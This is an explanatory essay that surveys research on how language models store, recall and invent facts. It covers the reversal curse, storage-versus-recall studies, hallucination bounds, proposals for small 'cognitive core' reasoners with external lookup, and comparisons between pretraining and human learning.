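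Leading models can differ a great deal in what they know. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, among three leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on closed-book questions, GPT-5 56% and Claude Opus 4.5 31%. Web search hides most of this difference, as they scored 84%, 78% and 73% on a separate set of questions that allowed it.

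### From a name to an attribute

A model keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in its prompt, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest of the layer processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

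In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues worked out how two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by":

1. The early layers build up the vector at the last token of the name. By the middle layers it carries many attributes associated with Beats Music, whatever the prompt goes on to ask.
2. The words "is owned by" shape the vector at the end of the prompt, so that it represents the kind of answer needed.
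3. In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt reads from the name's vector and picks out the attribute that fits, which makes "Apple" the most probable next token.

They found the order by cutting the connections between positions a few layers at a time and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a longer example in 2025. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". The researchers built a substitute for parts of the model that is easier to interpret. It is made of units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features together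 activated features that make "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" by a more direct path.

To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and substituted California's, and the model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia's features it answered "Atlanta". This is good evidence for the Dallas example, but the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and recall may work differently in the rest.

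A database would answer the same question by finding the row for Texas and reading the entry under "capital". In the model, several paths raise the probability of "Austin", and if none of them is strong, the model will still rank some other token highest. The model also uses the weights involved for other tasks. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that an edit meant to suppress verbatim recitation also damaged closed-book recall of facts, but left open-book answers intact.

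### Words without the fact

Models know facts better if their training text mentions them often. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents in a model's training data relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

How the text states a fact also matters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this with 100,000 invented people, each with a date and place of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They trained a small model on biographies of all these people and on questions and answers about half of them, then asked it the same kinds of question about the other half.

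When each person had a single biography, the model learned the biographies word for word but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. When each had five, with different wordings and the sentences in a different order, it answered about 97% correctly. Further training on questions did not fix the problem in the model trained on single biographies.

The vectors inside the models suggest why. With five biographies per person, the employer was already detectable in the vector at the person's name, where a later layer could pick it out. With only one, the model had tied the employer to the preceding words in the biography, so it could supply the employer at that point in the text but not when a question gave only the name.

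In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five biographies each. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from about 4% to about 87%. Reading several biographies of each celebrity had apparently taught the model to attach facts to names, including the names of people it had read about only once. The internet is full of well-documented people, so the 10% figure is too low to be a good guide to what a commercial model can answer. Still, the experiment behind that figure shows that a model can hold the exact words of a fact without being able to use the fact, which is the opposite of what the student comparison predicts.

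### From A to B, but not from B to A

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. They trained GPT-3 further on descriptions of invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". When the training text put the description before the name, the model could give the right name for a description 97% of the time, but the right description for a name only about 0.1% of the time. Varied wording, which had helped with the biographies, did not help here, because none of the 30 wordings of each fact put the name first.

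GPT-4 also often fails to reverse facts about real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually could not name her son when given her name. Over about 1,500 pairs of celebrities and parents, it named the parent 79% of the time and the child 33% of the time. This gap makes more sense for a system that has learned to predict what comes next than for one that stores relationships like a family tree, which can be read in both directions. Many pages about Tom Cruise go on to mention his mother, but few pages begin with her.

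This failure does not occur when the fact is in the context window: if the prompt includes "A is B", the model can easily answer a question about B. So the failure concerns what training stores in the weights, and does not show that the model misunderstands the word "is".

### Empty shelves and lost keys

A wrong answer could mean that the model's weights do not contain the fact or that the model failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by testing 13 models in two ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

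To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, about 100 words on average, and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's answers to either task were right. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four short questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). They counted the fact as known only if most of the answers to all four were right.

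The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they did not reason first, they still failed the second test on a quarter to a third of them. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, but recall failures became more common.

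This changes the explanation of the earlier findings about rare facts, which are usually stored but harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the facts it had stored, it could recall 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones.

The reversal curse has also weakened. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order, a much smaller gap than GPT-4's. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models can recognise an answer that they can't produce.

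The gap between storage and recall comes partly from how they were defined. A model had to pass only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. The preceding passage may also help a model work out an answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that could be guessed. Developers are especially likely to train models on Wikipedia, so 95–98% is not an estimate of how much models retain from the web as a whole. The comparisons between popular and rare facts, and between the two directions, are more reliable because each comparison used the same definitions on both sides.

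### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that this helps even with questions that need no working out, such as where Oasis played their first gig. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. It helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5's gap between the two directions shrank from nine points to two, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts shrank from 21 points to 12.5.

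Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and two sets of 1,000 questions, most of which needed only one fact to answer.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 21% to 26% on one set and from 46% to 55% on the other. The repeated words carried no information, so the benefit must have come from the additional computation the model performs for each extra token. On the first set, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

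Real reasoning worked better than filler. It rarely contained a chain of logic but often mentioned related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. They compare the effect to priming in human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. But the related facts come from the model's own weights and may be wrong. When the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was substantially more likely to be invented too.

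Models don't always use this ability well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model to think step by step raised its closed-book scores by just over one percentage point, but did not improve its mathematics scores. It also found that training can teach models to recall better.

### Why models invent answers

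In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues give a purely statistical explanation for some of the answers that models invent. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out a sum it has never seen.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people who appear exactly once. A person who appears once could easily not have appeared at all, so the number of such people indicates how many others the training set missed. Alan Turing devised an estimate on this basis: the chance that the next case will be a new one is about equal to the share of cases seen exactly once. Here that is 20%. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, about one question in five will concern someone whose birthday the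 model has never seen. A model that always answers will get nearly all of these wrong. In general,

error rate ≥ s − ε,

where s is the share of prompts that appear exactly once in training, leaving out those answered "I don't know". The correction ε is small if the training set is large, there are many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that things it considers 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

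The number of facts a model has seen once indicates how many it has never seen. The model has to invent those unseen facts, not the ones it has seen once.

The argument builds on Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That paper finds no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear several times in its training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or to get arithmetic wrong, so these errors need another explanation. Failure of recall is an obvious candidate. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one of the 2023 bounds becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

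The bound also assumes that the model answers. A model could decline every question about a person it has never read about, but pretraining works against this because the training text seldom has "I don't know" where a birthday should be. According to Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), a model that is perfectly calibrated on rare facts may have to give some probability to false completions. Later training can teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues think that tests which reward guessing then push it back towards answering, as an exam without negative marking does to a student.

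Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer questions. Features that promote declining are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Apparently, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model had not learned his papers well enough to answer correctly.

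### Facts in a searchable store

Current models can answer a very large number of factual questions, so they do much better at looking things up, the first of the four tests for a searchable store, than the slogan "not a database" suggests. But a model can recall a fact more easily when the prompt first mentions related facts, and can fail to recall it when the question is reversed, whereas a library catalogue finds a book equally well by author or by title.

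Researchers still cannot list all the facts a model knows. Calderon and colleagues had to supply the facts they tested, and fully profiling one leading model on 2,150 of them cost about $500. The profile also does not show where the model learned a fact.

Researchers have had some success changing single facts in a model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its answers to differently worded questions changed as well. But Roi Cohen and colleagues later found that such edits often fail to update other facts that depend on the edited one. Correcting a database entry can also leave related entries out of date, but an administrator can find and correct those.

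### Half-remembered facts

Many of these failures resemble a student's. Calderon and colleagues compare stored facts that a model cannot recall to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word and often find it by thinking of related things. They also point out that people can often recognise an answer they could not have produced, as Bahrick's former students may have done with Spanish vocabulary. People's recall also depends on direction, as most language learners find it easier to translate a foreign word into their own language than to come up with the foreign word.

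The resemblance is weaker for new information. Someone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film can immediately say who directed it and what Barrington directed. GPT-3 could not answer both questions after training on 30 versions of the sentence, although models can when the sentence is in the context window. In this respect, a person reading a text is more like a model with the text in context than a model pretrained on it.

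Models and students also handle doubt differently. Former Open University psychology students underrated what they still knew. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93% of the questions on Artificial Analysis' test, and it gave wrong answers to 73% of those it did not get right, even though the test had no penalty for declining to answer.

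## Whether reasoning can exist without stored facts

Pretraining leaves models with a great many facts, which contradicts the third step of the student comparison. The fourth step, that ability can exist without the facts, could still be true. Ordinary models can't be used to test this because they have both ability and facts, so researchers have tried removing stored knowledge from trained models and keeping facts out of new ones.

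### The cognitive core

In 2025 Karpathy described a race to build a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* defines this as a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". He later told Patel that a billion parameters might be enough. He thought you could have a productive conversation with such a model, and that if you asked it for an obscure fact, it would detect that it lacked the answer and look it up.

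Karpathy's main argument is that models rely on what they have memorised, so they do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He thinks people benefit from being bad at memorising because it forces them to look for general patterns. He also thinks models are large mostly because they have to compress so much rubbish. A random document from a pretraining set is more likely to be a jumble of stock symbols than a newspaper article. He suggests having an intelligent model filter the training data, then training a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation).

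A few weeks before Karpathy's post, the essay *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed much the same thing, a "pure-reasoner model", mainly to save money. A model's running cost depends on its number of parameters, and the essay assumes that most of them store facts. Generating a long passage of reasoning therefore means paying to run those parameters at every token, whether or not the facts are needed. The essay also suggests a safety benefit, since people could read the facts the model fetched and so learn something about what it was working on. It acknowledges that nobody knows how to train a capable model without also training a good memoriser, because every sentence of pretraining text encourages both.

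The blogger Sean Goedecke makes the economic case with the example of a model that handles email. Giving it a brief summary from a search costs far less than using a model large enough to know the subject already. He says the main objection is that reasoning might require a lot of background knowledge.

A cognitive core would still contain facts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, more than three times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. Karpathy concedes that the model would need "some basic curriculum" of knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything could not reason on its own. He proposes dropping the obscure facts, which is a weaker claim than the fourth step of the student comparison.

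### Feldman's argument for memorising

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman (2019) gave a mathematical reason to doubt that a learner can forget the details of its training examples and stay accurate. He wanted to explain why image classifiers memorise their training examples, even odd and mislabelled ones, and still do well on new images.

His explanation is that real data has a long tail. Photographs of birds include many pictures of common species in ordinary poses, but also a huge variety of rare combinations of species, angle and background, most of which turn up once or twice. Patterns learned from the common cases may not help with the rare ones. Feldman says that a learner has memorised an example if it gets the example right only because it trained on it:

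mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, after training with i] − Pr[correct on i, after training without i].

A value near 1 means that the rest of the data gave the learner no way to work out the answer.

Suppose a program has to learn which country each town is in. It gets 1,000 training examples, and 200 of them name a town that appears only once. Of these towns, 100 are medium-sized and will each come up in one future question in 1,000. The other 100 are hamlets and will each come up in one question in a million. Memorising the medium-sized towns will raise the program's accuracy by 100 × 0.1 = 10 percentage points, and memorising the hamlets will raise it by 0.01 points. But the program has seen each name only once, so it can't tell the two groups apart and has to memorise all 200 to gain the 10 points.

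Feldman's theorem generalises this. If a learner fails to fit some of the examples that appear once, then

extra error ≥ τ₁ × (number of such examples),

where the extra error is measured against the best possible learner and τ₁ is the average true frequency of a case that has appeared exactly once. In the example, τ₁ is about 0.0005, so every town that the program declines to memorise costs it 0.05 points. Feldman also worked out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of thing, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples appear once, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

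Some evidence supports the theory. Feldman cites image classifiers that other researchers trained with a privacy guarantee, which prevents models from memorising individual examples. These classifiers scored 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, while the same models trained without the guarantee scored 92.8%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and language also supported the theory, but says it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind apply to typical datasets.

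Feldman's argument concerns answers that a learner cannot work out from other examples, such as the location of a hamlet. A model with a gazetteer in its context window could locate every hamlet without memorising any of them. Feldman therefore shows that closed-book accuracy requires memorising. Supporters of the cognitive core accept this, since their model would look facts up. His argument counts against their view only if reasoning also has a long tail of rare techniques that each appear only a few times in training.

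### Rare skills

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to rare skills by planting two invented tasks in ordinary pretraining text. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. Both tasks used 100 arbitrarily chosen tokens. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to do clock arithmetic on them. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs from training, so a model could get those right only by learning the rule.

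When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them, and they also did well on the held-back pairs. In a smaller model, an example of a rare task shifted the weights in a useful direction, but updates from ordinary text pushed them back before the next example arrived. In a larger model, those updates hardly disturbed the weights that the rare task relied on, so progress accumulated. The models learned less when the gaps between examples were longer, even though the total number of examples was the same.

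They also analysed a simplified version mathematically. There, a model with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility,

u = π × λ,

where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature contributes to it. Suppose one task makes up half of the data and its tenth most useful feature has a λ of 0.01. That feature's utility is 0.005. The most useful feature of a task that makes up 0.25% of the data, with a λ of 1, has a utility of only 0.0025. A small model would therefore refine the common task before it learned the first thing about the rare one.

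This seems to conflict with Karpathy's view that a poor memory helps a learner to generalise. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues conclude, in line with Feldman, that memorising can support abstraction, because a model that retains rare examples for longer has more examples to learn a rule from. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) similarly argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

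But the same experiments suggest a way to build a cognitive core. The small models in the simplified version could represent every task, and failed because of the mixture of data they were trained on. The researchers suggest that making a task more common in the training data might be more efficient than making the model larger, which is close to Karpathy's plan to filter the data. They planted only two tasks and trained no model near the size of a leading one, so the results show a plausible mechanism but not how many of a commercial model's skills depend on it.

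### Which documents an answer depends on

If models reasoned by recalling answers, the documents that most influenced a correct answer would tend to contain that answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were simple, covering two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

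The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to delete it, train the model again and see how the answer changed. Nobody could afford to do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function,

I(x) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) is the direction in which document x pushes the weights, ∇f is the direction that most changes the model's prediction of the answer, and H describes how the training error curves around the current weights. If the two directions line up, the document had a large influence. The researchers calculated this influence for 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in all.

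Answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which was given more obscure questions. Answers to the mathematical questions appeared there 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. When the researchers searched part of the sample, they did find documents with answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents had not been especially influential.

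The documents that most influenced the models' answers to mathematics questions usually demonstrated a method. For questions about slopes, they included code and textbook exercises that used the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). At least one such document ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was ten times as common among the top documents for mathematics as in the training data overall.

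Ruis and colleagues examined only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models could in principle have relied on rare documents that the sample missed, though the researchers think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. They also tested only mathematics that the models could already do reliably. A follow-up, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), applied the idea by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text. The models then benefited more from pretraining on language, code and mathematics.

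This is good evidence that models can reason without looking up a stored answer, but weaker evidence that they can reason without stored knowledge, because they still have to know the formula for a slope. They learned it from documents that stated or applied it, much as they learned facts.

### Deleting what few texts use

Merullo and colleagues tested separability more directly, by cutting parts out of a finished model. Their edit, which damaged closed-book recall but left open-book answers almost intact, worked in four steps:

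1. They ran OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public, on about 20 million tokens of text. At selected weight matrices they recorded the signals going in and how the prediction error would respond to changes in the signals coming out.
2. They rewrote each matrix as a sum of many simpler components and used the records to estimate the curvature of each one, meaning how sharply the average error would rise if someone disturbed it.
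3. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the model's 32 layers.
4. They tested the edited model on the same tasks as the original.

A component that helps with thousands of texts has high curvature, because disturbing it makes the model worse at all of them. Disturbing a component used only to recite one poem greatly affects that poem but barely changes the model's average performance across texts. The edit therefore removes memorised text without a list of it, although the researchers used some known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

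| Task | Example | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Deciding whether a chain of "and", "or" and "not" is true | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | Trivia, with the relevant Wikipedia page supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | Trivia, with nothing supplied | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | Two-digit sums and word problems | 66–74% |
| Recitation | Continuing a memorised passage | 3–16% |

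Mathematics suffered more than factual recall, which is surprising if mathematics is a pure case of reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model set up the sum correctly but added it incorrectly. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and both wrote the total as 20 + 80 + 160, but the original answered 260 and the edited model answered 220.

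The edited model could still plan a solution but made mistakes in the arithmetic. On a harder benchmark, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the research, compares this to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. But the model may instead calculate using precise mechanisms that it rarely needs for other text, which the edit would also remove. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

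Goodfire presents the work as progress on Karpathy's question about removing knowledge, and the results fit his version fairly well. The edited model kept its logic and lost mostly obscure facts. The edit hardly affected accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%.

There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that reasoning needs no facts. The edited model kept about three-quarters or more of its closed-book performance, so the experiment doesn't show how it would reason without its facts. Some of the logic tests supply all the rules in the prompt, including one about an invented language similar to pig Latin. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored only 23% on a mathematics benchmark before the edit, so it had limited reasoning to lose. The edit made the model slightly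 worse at predicting ordinary text, and the researchers warn that the memories would probably return with further training.

### Keeping facts out during pretraining

One reader of *A Technique of Pure Reason* suggested giving a model, during pretraining, the knowledge it needed to predict each token, so that its weights would only have to learn reasoning. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) built something similar at Cornell University, described in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

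They started with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. A program found statements of fact, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and stored each one in a database as an entity, a relation and a value: Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. It also inserted a lookup into the text just before the date. The model then trained on the text in the usual way, except that the returned values did not count towards its score:

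L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 if the token came from the database and 1 otherwise. Training therefore rewarded the model for asking for Napoleon's birth date and for using the answer, but not for knowing it. The finished database held 54.6 million facts.

The researchers tested the models by having them write biographies and measuring the percentage of statements that a trusted source supported, a score called FactScore.

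| Model | Parameters | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same text | 382 million | 14.0 |
| Limited memory model, database off | 382 million | 12.8 |
| Limited memory model, database on | 382 million | 31.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 |

With its database, the small model nearly matched one 18 times its size. The larger model had no database, so the result shows how much storage a lookup can save but isn't evidence about reasoning. The limited memory models did show ability comparable to that of standard models, doing as well on five tests of language understanding.

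With the database off, the limited memory model did slightly worse than the standard one, though both scores were low because neither model had learned much about the people in question. On a test of completing factual statements, the standard model scored 52.0%, while the limited memory model scored 58.1% with the database on and 38.5% with it off. So the method kept some facts out of the weights, but many got in anyway. It's also hard to say what a leading model would lose, since a standard model of this size has learned few facts to begin with.

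The researchers also varied the share of facts they moved to the database, starting with those a standard model found hardest to learn. The more facts they moved, the better the model predicted text. Its scores for language understanding also held up, although the researchers had thought that moving easy, common facts might harm its general abilities.

*Co-LMLM* (Yair Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method by replacing written lookups with vectors. When the model needs a fact, the software retrieves the stored snippet whose vector best matches the model's internal vector. A version with 360 million parameters, trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult. It scored 0.5% without its database, and a standard model with the same training scored 1.3%. The facts moved out of the model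 are in a searchable store, where each snippet is linked to its source document and anyone can delete it without retraining the model.

### Small models that reason well

Small models trained hard on reasoning offer another test of the cognitive core. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that comes closer to the strongest large models in competition mathematics and programming than on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand broad knowledge. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports the same weakness in the model's predecessor, which had half as many parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* concludes that reasoning and knowledge are "only partially coupled".

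*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compared 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that factual recall rose by a similar amount each time model size was multiplied by the same factor. Size accounted for about 79% of the variation in recall between models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on obscure facts that can't be worked out from general knowledge, and found that newer models know no more of them than older models of the same size. Developers have kept improving the reasoning of small models, but they haven't managed to fit more facts into them.

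This is the best evidence that reasoning can be partly separated from stored facts. But a 3-billion-parameter model still has room for about 100 million facts at 100 bits each, so it is far from having none. Its abilities may also have come partly from a larger model, since Karpathy told Patel that almost every small model learns partly by imitating one. If so, a good small model shows that reasoning takes up little space once learned, but leaves open whether the larger model could have learned to reason without memorising so much. Semantic dementia leaves the same question open, because the patients who keep some reasoning after losing facts had spent decades learning those facts.

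### Knowing what to look up

A cognitive core would depend on searching well, and people usually need some knowledge to know what to search for. An engineer who has never heard of resonance may not realise there is anything to look up when a bridge starts to sway in the wind. Expert chess players similarly see what matters in a position because they remember many others.

Yair Feldman and colleagues found that, on questions about little-known people and things, most of their model's mistakes came from retrieving the wrong fact. Fewer came from failing to look anything up, and the model rarely misused a fact once it had the right one. Forcing it to do a lookup before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. So the model was much better at using facts than at finding them. These were easy cases, too, since it is clear what to look up when the question is about someone's birthplace.

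One reply is that a searcher does not need the right word, because modern search systems match meanings. A description of a swaying bridge could turn up an article on resonance. The Cornell model, which searches with vectors, did better than a version that had to write out its questions, possibly because a vector can carry more of the surrounding context than a short question. *A Technique of Pure Reason* suggests that the reasoner could also consult a larger, more knowledgeable model. That would work, but somebody would still have to train the larger model to memorise.

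Karpathy's own reply is to keep the basic curriculum, which leaves open how much it must contain. The Cornell experiments give only limited evidence that it could contain very little. Moving even common facts out of the weights did no measurable harm, but the first database held only facts that could be written as an entity, a relation and a value, such as birth dates and birthplaces, and people rarely need Napoleon's date of birth to reason about anything else. The fact that wind can make a bridge sway doesn't fit that pattern, so it stayed in the weights, along with most of what an engineer would use to work out what was wrong with the bridge.

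## How pretraining differs from a student's learning

An engineering student might learn about resonance from a lecture, a textbook chapter and a few exercises. A model learns about it through tiny corrections to its weights from every training page that mentions it, mixed with corrections from unrelated pages such as recipes and football reports. The differences that matter here are those that change the result, because the student comparison could be wrong about how a model learns and still describe what it has learned by the end.

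### How much each one reads

The most obvious difference is the amount of language. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk. A keen reader adds about 10 million words a year.

| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child aged 5 | 6 million to 60 million words |
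| Adult aged 20 | 30 million to 400 million words |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion tokens |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens |

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 3's training text was some 28,000 times as long as everything the best-read 20-year-old has heard or read. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86,000 years to finish it. (*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, a 2026 paper on small models, puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times. But its own figures, 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 100 million words for a 13-year-old, imply about 150,000 times.)

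This helps explain why a leading model retains facts about far more subjects than any person does. It is less clear why a model needs so much more text than a person to acquire general ability.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests what models can learn from about as much language as a person encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. These entries did worse on GLUE, a set of tests that includes reading comprehension and inference. Wilcox et al. (2025) similarly concluded from the first challenge that a human-sized dataset is enough to learn robust generalisations about language, though the models did not learn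 them the way people do.

The small models could not reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt, an ability Karpathy gives as an example of a model "becoming intelligent". Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that models develop the internal mechanism for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly five to nine times as much language as the best-read 20-year-old in Frank's comparison has encountered. A child who has heard a tiny fraction of that much language can learn the rules of a new board game.

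Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of what 20 individual children heard and said at home. With an average child's transcripts, about 142,000 tokens, one model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 55% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. With all 20 children's transcripts, it scored 67%. On a test of everyday knowledge about objects, people and places, it scored 50% in both cases. But the combined transcripts came to only 2.8 million tokens, which a child in a talkative home would hear in about two months, so they don't show what a whole childhood of speech could teach. The models also resembled real children in that how well they predicted a word was related to the age at which children learn it.

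Frank suggests that children need less language than models do because evolution has prepared their brains, because they also see, hear and touch what people are talking about, and because adults talk with them and adapt to them. He adds that tests for children are simpler and come with more help, which may account for part of the gap.

All of these explanations are open to dispute. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and models differ, Gwern argues that the quantity of sensory data cannot be essential, because deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence. This is a weaker objection to the idea that experience gives words their meaning, because a blind child still handles a cup while hearing the word. The 2025 BabyLM challenge tested interaction by letting entrants use a larger model as a teacher to correct or score the small model's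 writing. Models generally scored higher in the category without a teacher. Many entrants also gave their models a curriculum, but changes to the model's design or training procedure usually worked better. Both results suggest that making pretraining more like school does not help much, though feedback from another language model is a poor substitute for conversation with a parent.

### Storing an event and learning from it

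People appear to have two systems for learning, and pretraining resembles only one of them. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues put forward in 1995, the hippocampus stores an event quickly and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly from many events. It works roughly like this:

1. When something happens, the hippocampus records it at once. It uses a separate pattern of activity for each event, so that similar events don't blur together.
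2. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays some of these records. *EVAF* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, notes that novelty and reward influence which ones.
3. Each replay changes the connections in the neocortex slightly. Because the neocortex uses overlapping patterns, it gradually picks up what the events have in common.

If the neocortex learned each event quickly, it would overwrite older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic interference. *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) explains that the two systems avoid this by learning at different speeds. The division between them may not be complete, however. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) simulated the neocortex alone and found that it could gradually store a limited number of individual examples, but generalised poorly after training.

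Pretraining resembles the slow system because it makes small changes to shared weights, but it has no equivalent of the fast system. A student who read a chapter yesterday may remember where they were sitting and which page confused them. The training program adjusts a model's weights without recording that the adjustment happened. A model can produce the sentence "I have read *1984*", but it has no memory of reading the book.

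Pretraining gives a model facts and skills but no memory for events. This difference from a student's learning may matter less than it seems, because the young people with developmental amnesia also learned facts and skills, although they forgot almost every lesson.

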